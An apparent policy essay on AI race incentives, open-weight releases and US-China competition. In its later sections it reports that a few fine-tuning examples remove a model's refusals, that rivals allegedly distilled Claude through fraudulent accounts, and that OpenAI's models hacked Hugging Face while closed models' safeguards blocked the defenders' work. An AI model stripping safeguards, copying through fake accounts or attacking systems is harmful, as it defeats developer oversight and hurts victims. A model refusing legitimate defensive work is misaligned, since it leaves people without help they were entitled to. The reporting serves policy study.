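Releasing model weights would not be enough to remove the reward for being first, since the methods for building the next model could stay private. Every lab would also have to publish everything. If two labs publish while a third keeps its best results secret, the third has its own research as well as theirs, so it can get ahead again and has a reason to hurry. Gan acknowledges that publication would have to be enforced. Each lab would prefer that the others publish while it does not, which is the prisoner's dilemma again, so somebody would have to check for hidden research.

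### What a release lag brings back

In practice, labs publish after a delay. Moonshot, for example, sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before releasing the weights, and work on a model starts months before its launch. Rivals also need time to copy a finding, even one published immediately, and Bostrom points out that this alone can give an inventor a brief monopoly. The relevant lag, *L*, runs from the day a lab can use a discovery to the day its rivals can use it too.

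The factor *e*^(*κL*) roughly estimates the value of such a lag. The table applies the baseline *κ* of 0.075 to two cases: a lab with two rivals that are level with each other, and a contest between two sides.

| Lead | Odds multiplied by | Chance of the prize, three labs | Chance of the prize, two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 months | 1.25 | 39% | 56% |
| 6 months | 1.57 | 44% | 61% |
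| 12 months | 2.5 | 55% | 71% |

A short publication lag thus limits how much a lab can gain by getting ahead. If rivals get everything after three months, no lead can last much longer than that, and the most a lab can gain is about five or six percentage points. But up to that limit, an extra month of lead can be worth as much as before, so two evenly matched labs that publish three months late may each still want to get one month ahead. Shortening the lag from twelve months to three would reduce how far ahead one lab can get, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the pressure to compete.

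Partial measures could still help if they made the prize depend less on timing, for instance by making it easier for customers to switch suppliers. When Gan halves *κ*, the research share of racing labs falls from 50 to 8 percent, the takeoff period lasts 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. Doubling *κ* raises the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent.

The figures for the value of a lead are fragile, however, because *κ* is derived from the assumed speed of the race, not from market data. The 1.7 percent hurdle in the lower-risk case implies a *κ* of only about 0.01, so a twelve-month lead multiplies the odds by 1.12 instead of 2.5. The assumptions about customers are the same in both cases, but *κ* is lower because a smaller reward for speed is enough to explain the same haste when haste is less dangerous. Evidence on how long companies keep customers after they no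 longer have the best model would be a much better basis for *κ*.

### When the rivals are two countries

Gan's racing model includes only labs in one domestic industry, and the paper mentions the spread of published findings abroad only as a complication. Applying the model to the United States and China means treating each country as a single competitor and assuming that military advantage and prestige depend on timing in the same way as commercial success. That is a big assumption, but the model helps separate two cases that people often treat as one.

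Suppose, in the first case, that every American and Chinese developer releases all its findings after three months and can use the other side's findings as soon as they are released. A country that could otherwise have got a year ahead, with a 71 percent chance of the prize, could get only three months ahead, with a 56 percent chance. If developers released their findings immediately, neither country could get ahead through research, and both would have the same reason to slow down that labs have under a common rule.

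If only American developers publish, their research helps China as much as it helps them, so they can't use it to build a lead. Chinese developers keep the whole reward for speed because their research helps only China, and they can add their private discoveries to everything the Americans publish. American developers lose their reason to rush but gain a strong reason to stop publishing, so one-sided openness is unlikely to last.

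In 2026, Chinese developers publish more than the leading American companies do. American labs can copy published Chinese methods, so Chinese developers can't easily use those methods to overtake. This should mildly reassure the American side, but it doesn't reduce the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which still keep their findings from one another. Chinese releases haven't removed the reward for being first either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the use of closed models grew along with that of open ones after DeepSeek released R1.

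*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a foreign rival in a separate model of a leading country and a follower. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That percentage is derived from the assumed gap and catch-up time, not measured. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it has fewer and fewer ideas left to borrow and must rely on its own slower research.

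In this model, a leader gains safety by keeping its ideas from spreading. Halving the rate of spread gives the leader about 15 months before the follower catches up. If the leader pauses for as long as it can and uses the time for safety research, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world falls from 29 to 18 percent. If only the leader published its ideas, the effect would be the opposite. In the simplified version of the formula, doubling the rate of spread cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.

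Publication that stays within one country also leaves foreign competition in place. If American labs shared all their findings with one another, kept them from China and slowed to the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, a Chinese rival that did not slow down would overtake them after about 13.6 months. Among the common research shares that keep the American lead, 2.5 percent gives the best chance of survival, but it leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe worldwide. That is lower than the 80 percent chance if both countries race at full speed, but far above the 6 percent that the labs could reach if they had no foreign rival.

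These figures apply only if the danger from both countries ends once either completes the takeoff period. If each country has to get through it separately, the risks are much higher, and the same 2.5 percent share leaves an 83 percent chance of catastrophe.

A leader might still choose to share if it received something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up the most dangerous line of research. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy and those countries promise not to seek nuclear weapons.

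Money would work less well than shared knowledge in such a deal. A follower that accepts regular payments falls further behind, and once it can no longer catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower expects this and refuses at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. Stafford and Trager find that the threat of a renewed race can sustain the deal even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

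The deal depends on the size of the gap between the leader and the follower. When being first matters a lot and smaller advances are also valuable, the follower has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some conditions the gap must be neither too small nor too large. The leader must also be able to withhold its discoveries from a follower that cheats. Open publication makes this hard, because the leader can't cut off one country without cutting off everyone.

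### Bostrom's case against openness

Bostrom defines openness as releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific insights as soon as practicable. This is close to the open publication in Gan's model, but Bostrom, unlike Gan, expects it to make the final stage of the race more closely contested. When everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build systems close to the best in the world.

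A close race takes away the leader's option to pause. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that developers can design and test only after the rest of the system works, and that takes another six months to finish. A leader with a year's advantage can do that work and still be first. In a close race, a team that stops to do it may lose the lead to a less careful one. The current American lead of three or four months in broad capability would already be too short. With more developers near the front, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without the mechanism, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

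A close race also makes it harder for developers to adopt safety measures that make a system less useful. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a large lead could accept the slower speed for a while and look for something better, but one with rivals close behind probably could not.

Bostrom also sees an important benefit in openness, which makes it less likely that one developer will become powerful enough to monopolize advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. The same effect could calm governments. If the race is a stag hunt, officials who came to see falling behind as a setback rather than a permanent defeat would need less assurance that the other side will hold back before doing so themselves.

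Bostrom doubts that wide distribution is good overall, though. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defense, a world with many independent powers may be unable to protect itself. Openness also lowers the chance that a single body can coordinate everyone. Considering only the effects of a closer race, he thinks openness is probably bad for humanity's long-term survival, but he stresses that the analysis is preliminary. He supports openness about safety techniques and developers' goals.

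Bostrom's analysis also contains the main idea behind Gan's result. He writes that developers have less motive to put speed ahead of safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even when they lose the race. But they have to believe that the sharing will continue. A lab that publishes early and plans to stop near the end of the race avoids some of the dangers of a close finish. Because it plans to stop, though, its early openness can't reassure anyone about who will control the final system.

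### What decides between them

The dispute depends partly on whether any lab can still come first. In Gan's ideal case, the labs finish together, so there is no lead to protect and no reward for taking risks. In Bostrom's case, developers share what they know but still compete to finish first, perhaps by adding one last insight or using more chips. The reward for winning is just as large, and they have less time to spare. Partial publication fits Bostrom's case better. Releasing findings six months late, or releasing weights but keeping the training methods secret, can bring rivals closer together without removing the reward for being first.

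Even complete and immediate publication would not ensure that the United States and China reached new capabilities at the same time if the country with more computing power could use shared findings faster. The labs in Gan's model all have equal computing power, but Kahl estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as Chinese companies do. Publication would shift the competition from ideas to hardware and give both governments more reason to fight over export controls. China might see an offer of mutual openness as a way to lock in the American advantage.

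Another difference is that the labs in Gan's model start level, so none has a lead that it could use for safety work and that publication could take away. The model therefore describes companies a few weeks apart reasonably well, but a leader that is a year ahead less well. Bostrom's argument also assumes that the leader would use its extra time for safety. A closed American lab that is four weeks ahead of another closed American lab has little time to lose by being open to China.

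Developers that are behind have their own reasons to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose it. This gives some support to openness, since a follower that can catch up by reading published research has less need to develop unsafely. However, players in a simplified game may not behave like AI companies, and helping the follower may put more pressure on the leader.

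Finally, the labs in Gan's model all agree about how dangerous their work is. If they don't, publication can make one reckless lab more dangerous, because every lab moves at the speed of the shared research, which depends on the average share of computing power the labs put into capability research. If one of the three labs ignored the danger and put in 95 percent while the other two stopped completely, the average would still be about 32 percent. According to the formula for arrival dates, all three labs would finish in about 21 months instead of 69, with a chance of catastrophe between 66 and 75 percent. Two countries that published everything but disagreed about the risk would face the same problem.

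Economic incentives outside Gan's model could speed research up or slow it down. Bostrom notes that a general rule of openness might slow research, because companies would invest less in discoveries they could not keep to themselves. A single lab that chose to publish would more plausibly speed research up, because its rivals would get its discoveries for free and could still profit from their own.

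Mutual publication therefore has a much better chance of easing competitive pressure than publication by one side. It would have to be nearly complete, nearly immediate and hard to reverse, and it would work best between developers with similar computing power and similar views of the danger. The United States and China do not meet these conditions. Only partial openness is available to them, and Bostrom's worry that openness would leave the leader less room to pause is a more realistic guide to its effects. That worry counts for less, however, when American companies already leave one another so little room.

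## What open-weight releases have done so far

Chinese companies have practiced partial openness on a large scale since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download. R1 was a reasoning model, which worked through problems in steps before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro followed in 2026. Over this period, American developers mostly became less willing to wait and US officials more worried about falling behind, which is the opposite of what should have happened if such releases eased competitive pressure. Some of this change would probably have happened without the releases.

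### Why Chinese companies give models away

A company without enough chips to serve its customers can release its model's weights and let other companies run the model for them. A few days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Chan told Krywko that releasing the weights lets a developer benefit from hardware that other companies have already paid for. Moonshot can still sell its own service alongside theirs.

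Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, reject the chip shortage as the main reason Chinese companies release open models. Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China and also releases the most open models, while smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to sell access first. They add that Chinese cloud providers have had idle computing capacity. This is a good argument against scarcity as the whole explanation, but other companies' idle chips didn't help Moonshot serve its subscribers in July, and releasing the weights is one way to put those chips to use. Alibaba also kept its Qwen 3 Max model closed, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, according to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

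Openness also attracts developers and customers. Z.ai kept its best model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after seeing R1's success. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said a company can become famous by releasing a model and then earn money from paid access and partnerships. Li also said American customers would not accept a Chinese company's paid service if its models weren't open. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, expects free models to create demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. Its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of that to developers running the free Qwen models on Alibaba's paid servers.

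Some founders give less commercial reasons for releasing their models openly. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earns respect.

The Chinese government encourages open releases. Its five-year plan for 2021–2025 promoted open-source communities, and President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Beijing also has a security motive, because a ministry or bank that holds a model's weights can run the model offline, and no supplier can cut off its access. But Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the state was involved in R1. They think officials embraced openness after seeing how well the rest of the world received the model.

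Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave a reason to doubt that open releases will continue. In March 2024, before the company released any Kimi weights, Yang said that giving away a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that laggards might do it "to stir things up." By August 2025 Moonshot had opened its K2 model, and Yang described the decision as partly belief and partly market strategy. Yang said that opening the model did not improve it but could bring in customers, such as a startup building a legal assistant on K2.

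A company that opens its models because it is behind may close them once it catches up. Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to start restricting the release of the strongest models around late 2028. Bostrom's analysis implies that rivals who expect models to be closed later have little reason to be reassured by openness now.

### Why the leading American companies mostly don't

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have more to lose because they already have paying customers and need the income to recover their training costs. Digital Today reports this need, along with worries about misuse, as reasons for keeping their models closed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because a developer cannot revoke or update weights after release. That concern may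 well be sincere, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company sells access to a closed model.

Companies in both the US and China tend to give away models they don't depend on selling. OpenAI and Google release some open-weight models but keep their most capable ones closed. Nvidia, by contrast, has an incentive to give models away, because it sells chips and gains from every additional model that runs on them. It releases its own Nemotron models openly.

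### American restrictions and Chinese openness

American policy may have made Chinese AI more open. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied what developers did on GitHub, a site for sharing code, around four American policy events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidized American chipmaking
- the export controls on advanced chips of October 2022
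- the expansion of those controls in October 2023
- a further revision of the export rules in December 2024.

They counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make to change or build on. For each project, they compared the number of forks in the weeks around an event with the number in the week just before it. They also tracked projects unrelated to language models, to separate interest in AI from a general rise in activity.

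Weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the China-linked group, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the US-linked group, or about one every year and a half. The gap was widest around events that directly restricted access to chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted more of their work than American researchers did toward methods that save computing power.

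Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and it does not prove that the restrictions caused the increase. With only four events, something else happening at the same time could easily affect the result. DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the last event. That release could have prompted many forks even without the restrictions.

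The method for separating the countries is also crude. The researchers counted forks made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, so if the researchers did not convert it, the "Chinese" group also includes forks made during most of the European working day and the American morning.

Even if the restrictions did cause the increase, the study can't show how Chinese openness affects American pressure, because it is about the reverse effect. All four events also took place before R1 came out.

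### The reaction to R1

R1 alarmed investors because it seemed to show that a strong model needed far less computing power than they had thought. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion in value, as Kahn reported in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (2025). DeepSeek later said that training R1 cost $294,000, a figure that excludes the cost of V3.

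President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also called a cheaper way of building AI "a positive," because American companies might find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions," according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (2025). Lower costs could have led to a calmer competition, but the four largest American technology companies went on to spend at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, according to a figure cited by Cheung and Wang, and planned to spend far more in 2026. They might have spent even more without R1, but investment on this scale suggests that the reward they expected had not collapsed.

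OpenAI's response to DeepSeek's R1 is the most direct evidence that a release increased the pressure. Sam Altman called the model impressive, called having a new competitor "invigorating," and wrote that "we will pull up some releases," meaning that OpenAI intended to launch some products sooner, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. His post doesn't show that OpenAI cut any safety testing to do so.

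Amodei used DeepSeek's R1 to argue for tighter chip controls. But he also thought R1 was about what one should expect from the normal fall in costs, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. A release can therefore strengthen the case for holding China back even if a rival considers it unsurprising.

The government's record on chips is less clear. After relaxing some limits in 2025, it tightened others in November 2026 with a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. The rule requires foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Lawmakers had complained about this gap in the chip controls for some time, so the rule is evidence that the rivalry continues, but not that open models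 made it worse.

Goldstein and Salib thought the rational response to R1 was a truce. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with an opponent ten miles away, may as well run, but two runners who are level should agree to cancel the race. They argue that the same holds for countries because a close race makes defeat more likely for each. They also expect that, if leads become more valuable as they grow, a small gain is worth least when the two sides are level.

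This is a good argument for negotiating, but a poor prediction of what governments will do without an agreement. Goldstein and Salib accept that runners should "run like mad" if their only options are winning and losing. R1 made the race look closer without giving either government a way to call it off. In stag hunt terms, it did not make American officials more confident that China would hold back.

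### Openness becomes American policy

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models, but as a way to compete. Chan agreed with the plan that the shortage of strong American open models leaves China an important channel for spreading its technology. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, described the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware" around the world. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The plan is therefore a sign of rising pressure to get models adopted, though not necessarily to build the most powerful one.

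Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, was more hopeful. Since both governments now favored open models, Werbach thought they could cooperate on technical standards, licensing, and ways to trace which model an attacker had used. The governments do share these interests, but each could still want the world to use its own country's models.

Kimi K3 caused similar alarm in July 2026. O'Brien's *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026) quotes the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the response an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one after R1. Some officials looked for ways to restrict Chinese models. Meanwhile, in Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organizations asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools,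 and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

Microsoft, Meta and IBM signed the open-weights letter, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out. The letter is mixed evidence. It opposed one kind of escalation and never mentioned China, but it defended openness as a way for the United States to lead, and several signatories had a commercial interest.

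Two weeks later, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced a program of open-weight models for science. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee, and wants researchers to adapt the models for work on fusion, materials and biology. The announcement focuses on shared scientific tools and does not invoke a race with China. The program is the least competitive of these American responses, but its aim is to speed up science, and it is not evidence that anyone is slowing AI down.

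### Cheaper models and the reward for speed

Open models have taken business that might have gone to closed ones. Chan reports that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, and Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor is among the American firms turning to Chinese models to save money. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent at times a year later, according to a study that Kotasthane and colleagues cite. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most buyers do.

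Whether this eases the pressure to hurry depends on how long a closed model can earn a premium before a free equivalent appears. If a company's new model earns an extra $1 billion a month until then, the premium is worth $12 billion if the free model arrives after twelve months, but only $3 billion if it arrives after three. The shorter period gives the company much less reason to build the model.

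The cost of a delay depends on what determines the free model's release date. If that date is fixed, each month of delay loses the company $1 billion, whether it started with twelve months of premium or three, so a shorter premium period reduces the total reward without reducing the reward for speed. If the free model instead always arrives three months after the closed one, perhaps because its developer learns from the closed model's answers, a month's delay mostly postpones the same $3 billion. The company can then wait without losing much, at least as far as its Chinese competitor is concerned.

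It would still have to worry about other American companies. The reward doesn't seem to be disappearing either, given the growing use of closed models after R1 and the valuation that Anthropic was seeking. The strongest Chinese models are getting closer, though. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index when it launched in October 2026, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). If free models of that quality become common, investors may stop funding very expensive training. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that open release may be intended to cut the income American companies use to pay for their next models. That might eventually slow the frontier, but only by weakening the American companies, which is unlikely to reassure Washington.

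### Shared tools and dependence

Two countries that rely on each other's technology have a reason to avoid cutting ties. Jin and colleagues found considerable use of open models across the US-China border. Chinese and American developers adopted the major open models at similar rates just after release, although growth leveled off sooner among the Americans. Researchers in the two countries mentioned Chinese open models in their papers about equally often. Company researchers worked with models from both countries and only modestly preferred those from their own country.

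American patents are the exception, often mentioning Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use Chinese models more than they are willing to admit in a legal document. The companies may also avoid those models in products they want to patent, and patent counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

But open weights create only weak dependence. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if Alibaba stops cooperating, and depends on Alibaba only for the next version. Chinese officials value open models for this independence, and Jin and colleagues interpret China's turn toward openness as protection against being cut off.

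Users can also improve a model without its developer's help. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official releases with 1,792 modified versions, most made by outside developers, and the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones. These improvements make shared tools more useful and the US and China less dependent on each other, while helping everyone develop AI faster.

Open-weight releases probably ease tension mainly through US politics. American companies that save money by using Chinese models have a reason to oppose a ban on them. This may restrain the US government, but it gives neither government a reason to slow its own developers.

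### The contest for other countries

Open models have also become a way to win influence abroad. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body based there, and Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen over Meta's Llama as the basis for a regional model, and Malaysia said it would build its domestic AI system around DeepSeek, as Digital Today reported.

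Some people in China and the United States see giving technology away as a form of competition. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that receive Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. In Washington, Senator Cotton (2026) urged the administration to adopt a "diffusion strategy that ensures U.S. AI dominance" at home and around the world.

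Competition to have other governments adopt their models gives the US and China a reason to hurry that did not exist when the best models were all closed and American. A government that has trained its engineers on Qwen and built public services around it will find it hard to switch, so each country wants its models adopted first. Hurrying is also riskier with open weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

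The contest for adoption is still less dangerous than a race to superintelligence. Singapore needed a model that worked well in Southeast Asian languages, not the most powerful one, and a country that loses this contest can try again with its next release. Foreign governments could also reward careful developers by making safety a condition of adoption. But Chan attributes the appeal of Chinese models so far to strong performance at little or no cost.

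## Copying, misuse and government limits on open models

Open-weight releases can ease competitive pressure only while rivals expect them to continue. The practice could end because of the risk that criminals and armies will use the models, the dispute over whether Chinese developers copied American ones, or Beijing's growing interest in controlling what leaves the country.

### What a developer can't take back

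Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot recall them or keep the safeguards in place. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little further training, as Gomes (2026) describes in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues undermined a model's safeguards by training it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough.

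Gomes points out that Qi's team did this to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as to the open Llama 2. The attack used a paid service through which OpenAI let customers adjust its model, so keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect it. But OpenAI could inspect the examples customers sent, refuse suspicious ones or close the service, while Meta could do none of this once people had downloaded Llama 2.

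Licenses do little to prevent military use. Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) that researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work, even though Meta's license prohibited military use. Such reports will probably lead defense officials to see their own country's open releases as helping a rival.

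How much harm an open model can do depends on how capable it is. When the American and British testing institutes assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did little to prevent its use for hacking. The model's limited skill reduced the risk more than its safeguards did, since it was well behind the strongest American models.

That margin may not last. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the released model was still far better at hacking than the one the institutes had tested.

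Much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from its general skill with software, which no developer wants to remove. Still, leaving material out of the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Restoring the missing knowledge requires finding good examples of it and paying for the training, while training on ten examples can be enough to remove a refusal.

### Whether open models help defenders

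The standard reply is that defenders need strong models too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team first tried to use closed American models for defense, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team then fought the attack with an open model from China, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

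This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, since examining an attack involves much of the same code and many of the same questions as carrying one out. It also shows that keeping a model closed doesn't prevent it from doing harm, because the attacker was a closed company's own system. But the Chinese model was useful partly because it refused fewer requests, and it would refuse fewer from criminals too. Closed developers could also solve the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version. Delangue also has a commercial interest in open models, because Hugging Face's business depends on them.

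Open weights also let outsiders look for faults. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?", 2026), by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing its safety does not. Universities and smaller governments can do the testing if they have the weights. They can publish what they find but can't make people who have already downloaded the model install a fix.

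Gomes argues that limits on open models may make the danger harder to see. If a government blocks these models without offering an alternative, people may turn to unapproved tools or to foreign suppliers that nobody audits. The evidence includes chip smuggling and a Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited chatbots. These examples show that people evade rules, but not that restrictions on open models would leave as many dangerous users as before. An unreleased model is also much harder to smuggle than chips.

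Gomes proposes building the control into hardware. A chip could produce a signed record of its work, and powerful chips could limit work that lacks such a record. Developers could still release models openly, but it would be harder to remove safeguards undetected. The change would take years because existing chips would need replacing, and small models already run on ordinary computers.

### Distillation and the quarrel over copying

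Distillation transfers some of a stronger model's skill to a weaker one. A developer asks the stronger model many questions in an area where it does well, such as finding bugs in software, and saves the answers. The developer then discards answers that fail a check, such as programs that don't run, and trains the weaker model to reproduce the rest one token at a time.

The weaker model assigns a probability *p* to each token in the stronger model's answer, and its error on that token is −ln *p*. If it gives the token a 20 percent chance, the error is 1.61. Training that raises the chance to 80 percent cuts the error to 0.22. Repeating this over millions of answers teaches the weaker model to write like the stronger one and, to some extent, to solve problems like it.

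Someone who has the stronger model's weights can distill it more efficiently, because they can see the probability it gave to every possible token instead of only the one it chose. The developer may also permit distillation, as DeepSeek did with R1. DeepSeek's own researchers used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's abilities on to smaller Qwen and Llama models.

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

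Compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, the first two totals are large enough to make a real difference to a model, and DeepSeek's total is fairly small. But it's impossible to tell from the number of exchanges how much of any model's ability came from Claude, and outsiders can't inspect the account records Anthropic used to identify the companies. Anthropic used the accusation to argue for chip controls, a policy it already supported.

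DeepSeek had already faced a similar complaint from OpenAI, which said after R1's release in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In a *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added synthetic text. They acknowledged that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. This explanation is plausible for R1, but it predates Anthropic's accusation and doesn't address the alleged fake accounts.

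Some Chinese experts also see China as the victim. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said certain countries hold back Chinese research while forcing China to hand over technology. Cui said export rules could stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese work.

In theory, distillation should reduce the reward for moving fast, much as openness does, because an American company's lead over a Chinese developer can last only until that developer copies its model.

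Copying without consent gives a leading lab reasons for secrecy and suspicion that a voluntary release does not. Moonshot chooses which methods to publish, and Anthropic can use them as easily as DeepSeek can. The answers that Moonshot allegedly took from Claude went to Moonshot alone, at least until it released a model trained on them. Anthropic's natural response is to check customers' identities, limit what foreign users can do and hide more of how its models reason, which makes honest sharing harder.

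Copying also gives American officials less reason to trust a Chinese promise to slow down. An official who believes that Chinese companies opened thousands of fake accounts will expect similar behavior under an agreement. The official may also conclude that China would fall behind if Washington cut off access, which makes a contest look easier to win and a deal less necessary.

### Openness and control in Chinese policy

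Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks many people read too much into one line of President Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech. They took his call for open-source development as a promise that open releases would continue. But Xi's next point was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by calling for better protection against losing control of it.

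Webster notes that Chinese officials have paired development with security for years. The phrase about open source goes back to the 2017 AI plan, which predates large language models, and it then meant sharing technology in general. Webster concludes that Beijing supports open models but hasn't decided how to balance them against security.

Officials had already been discussing limits before Xi spoke. Over the previous month, the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Straits Times article based on Reuters reporting. Two of the sources who described the meetings said the talks covered both open and closed models. Another idea under discussion was to make the theft of private AI technology an offense under the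 national security law. The sources also said any restrictions might apply only to future models.

One option China considered was to stop foreigners from downloading model weights but let them keep using the models as a service, according to OODAloop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. This would have ended the openness that matters here, because American developers could no longer have studied, modified or kept the models, though American customers could still have bought cheap access to them.

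Fear of American models was part of the reason. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and gave access only to selected American organizations. Chinese officials worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. Within about two months of Mythos's announcement, both governments had begun to treat their companies' best models as security assets.

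### The October draft

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission (商务部, 2026). The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

The new limits were a proposal, open for public comment until November 15. Only a temporary registration rule took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. It must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price.

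The technical thresholds are in an annex. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), explains that the core technology of a large model needs permission if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

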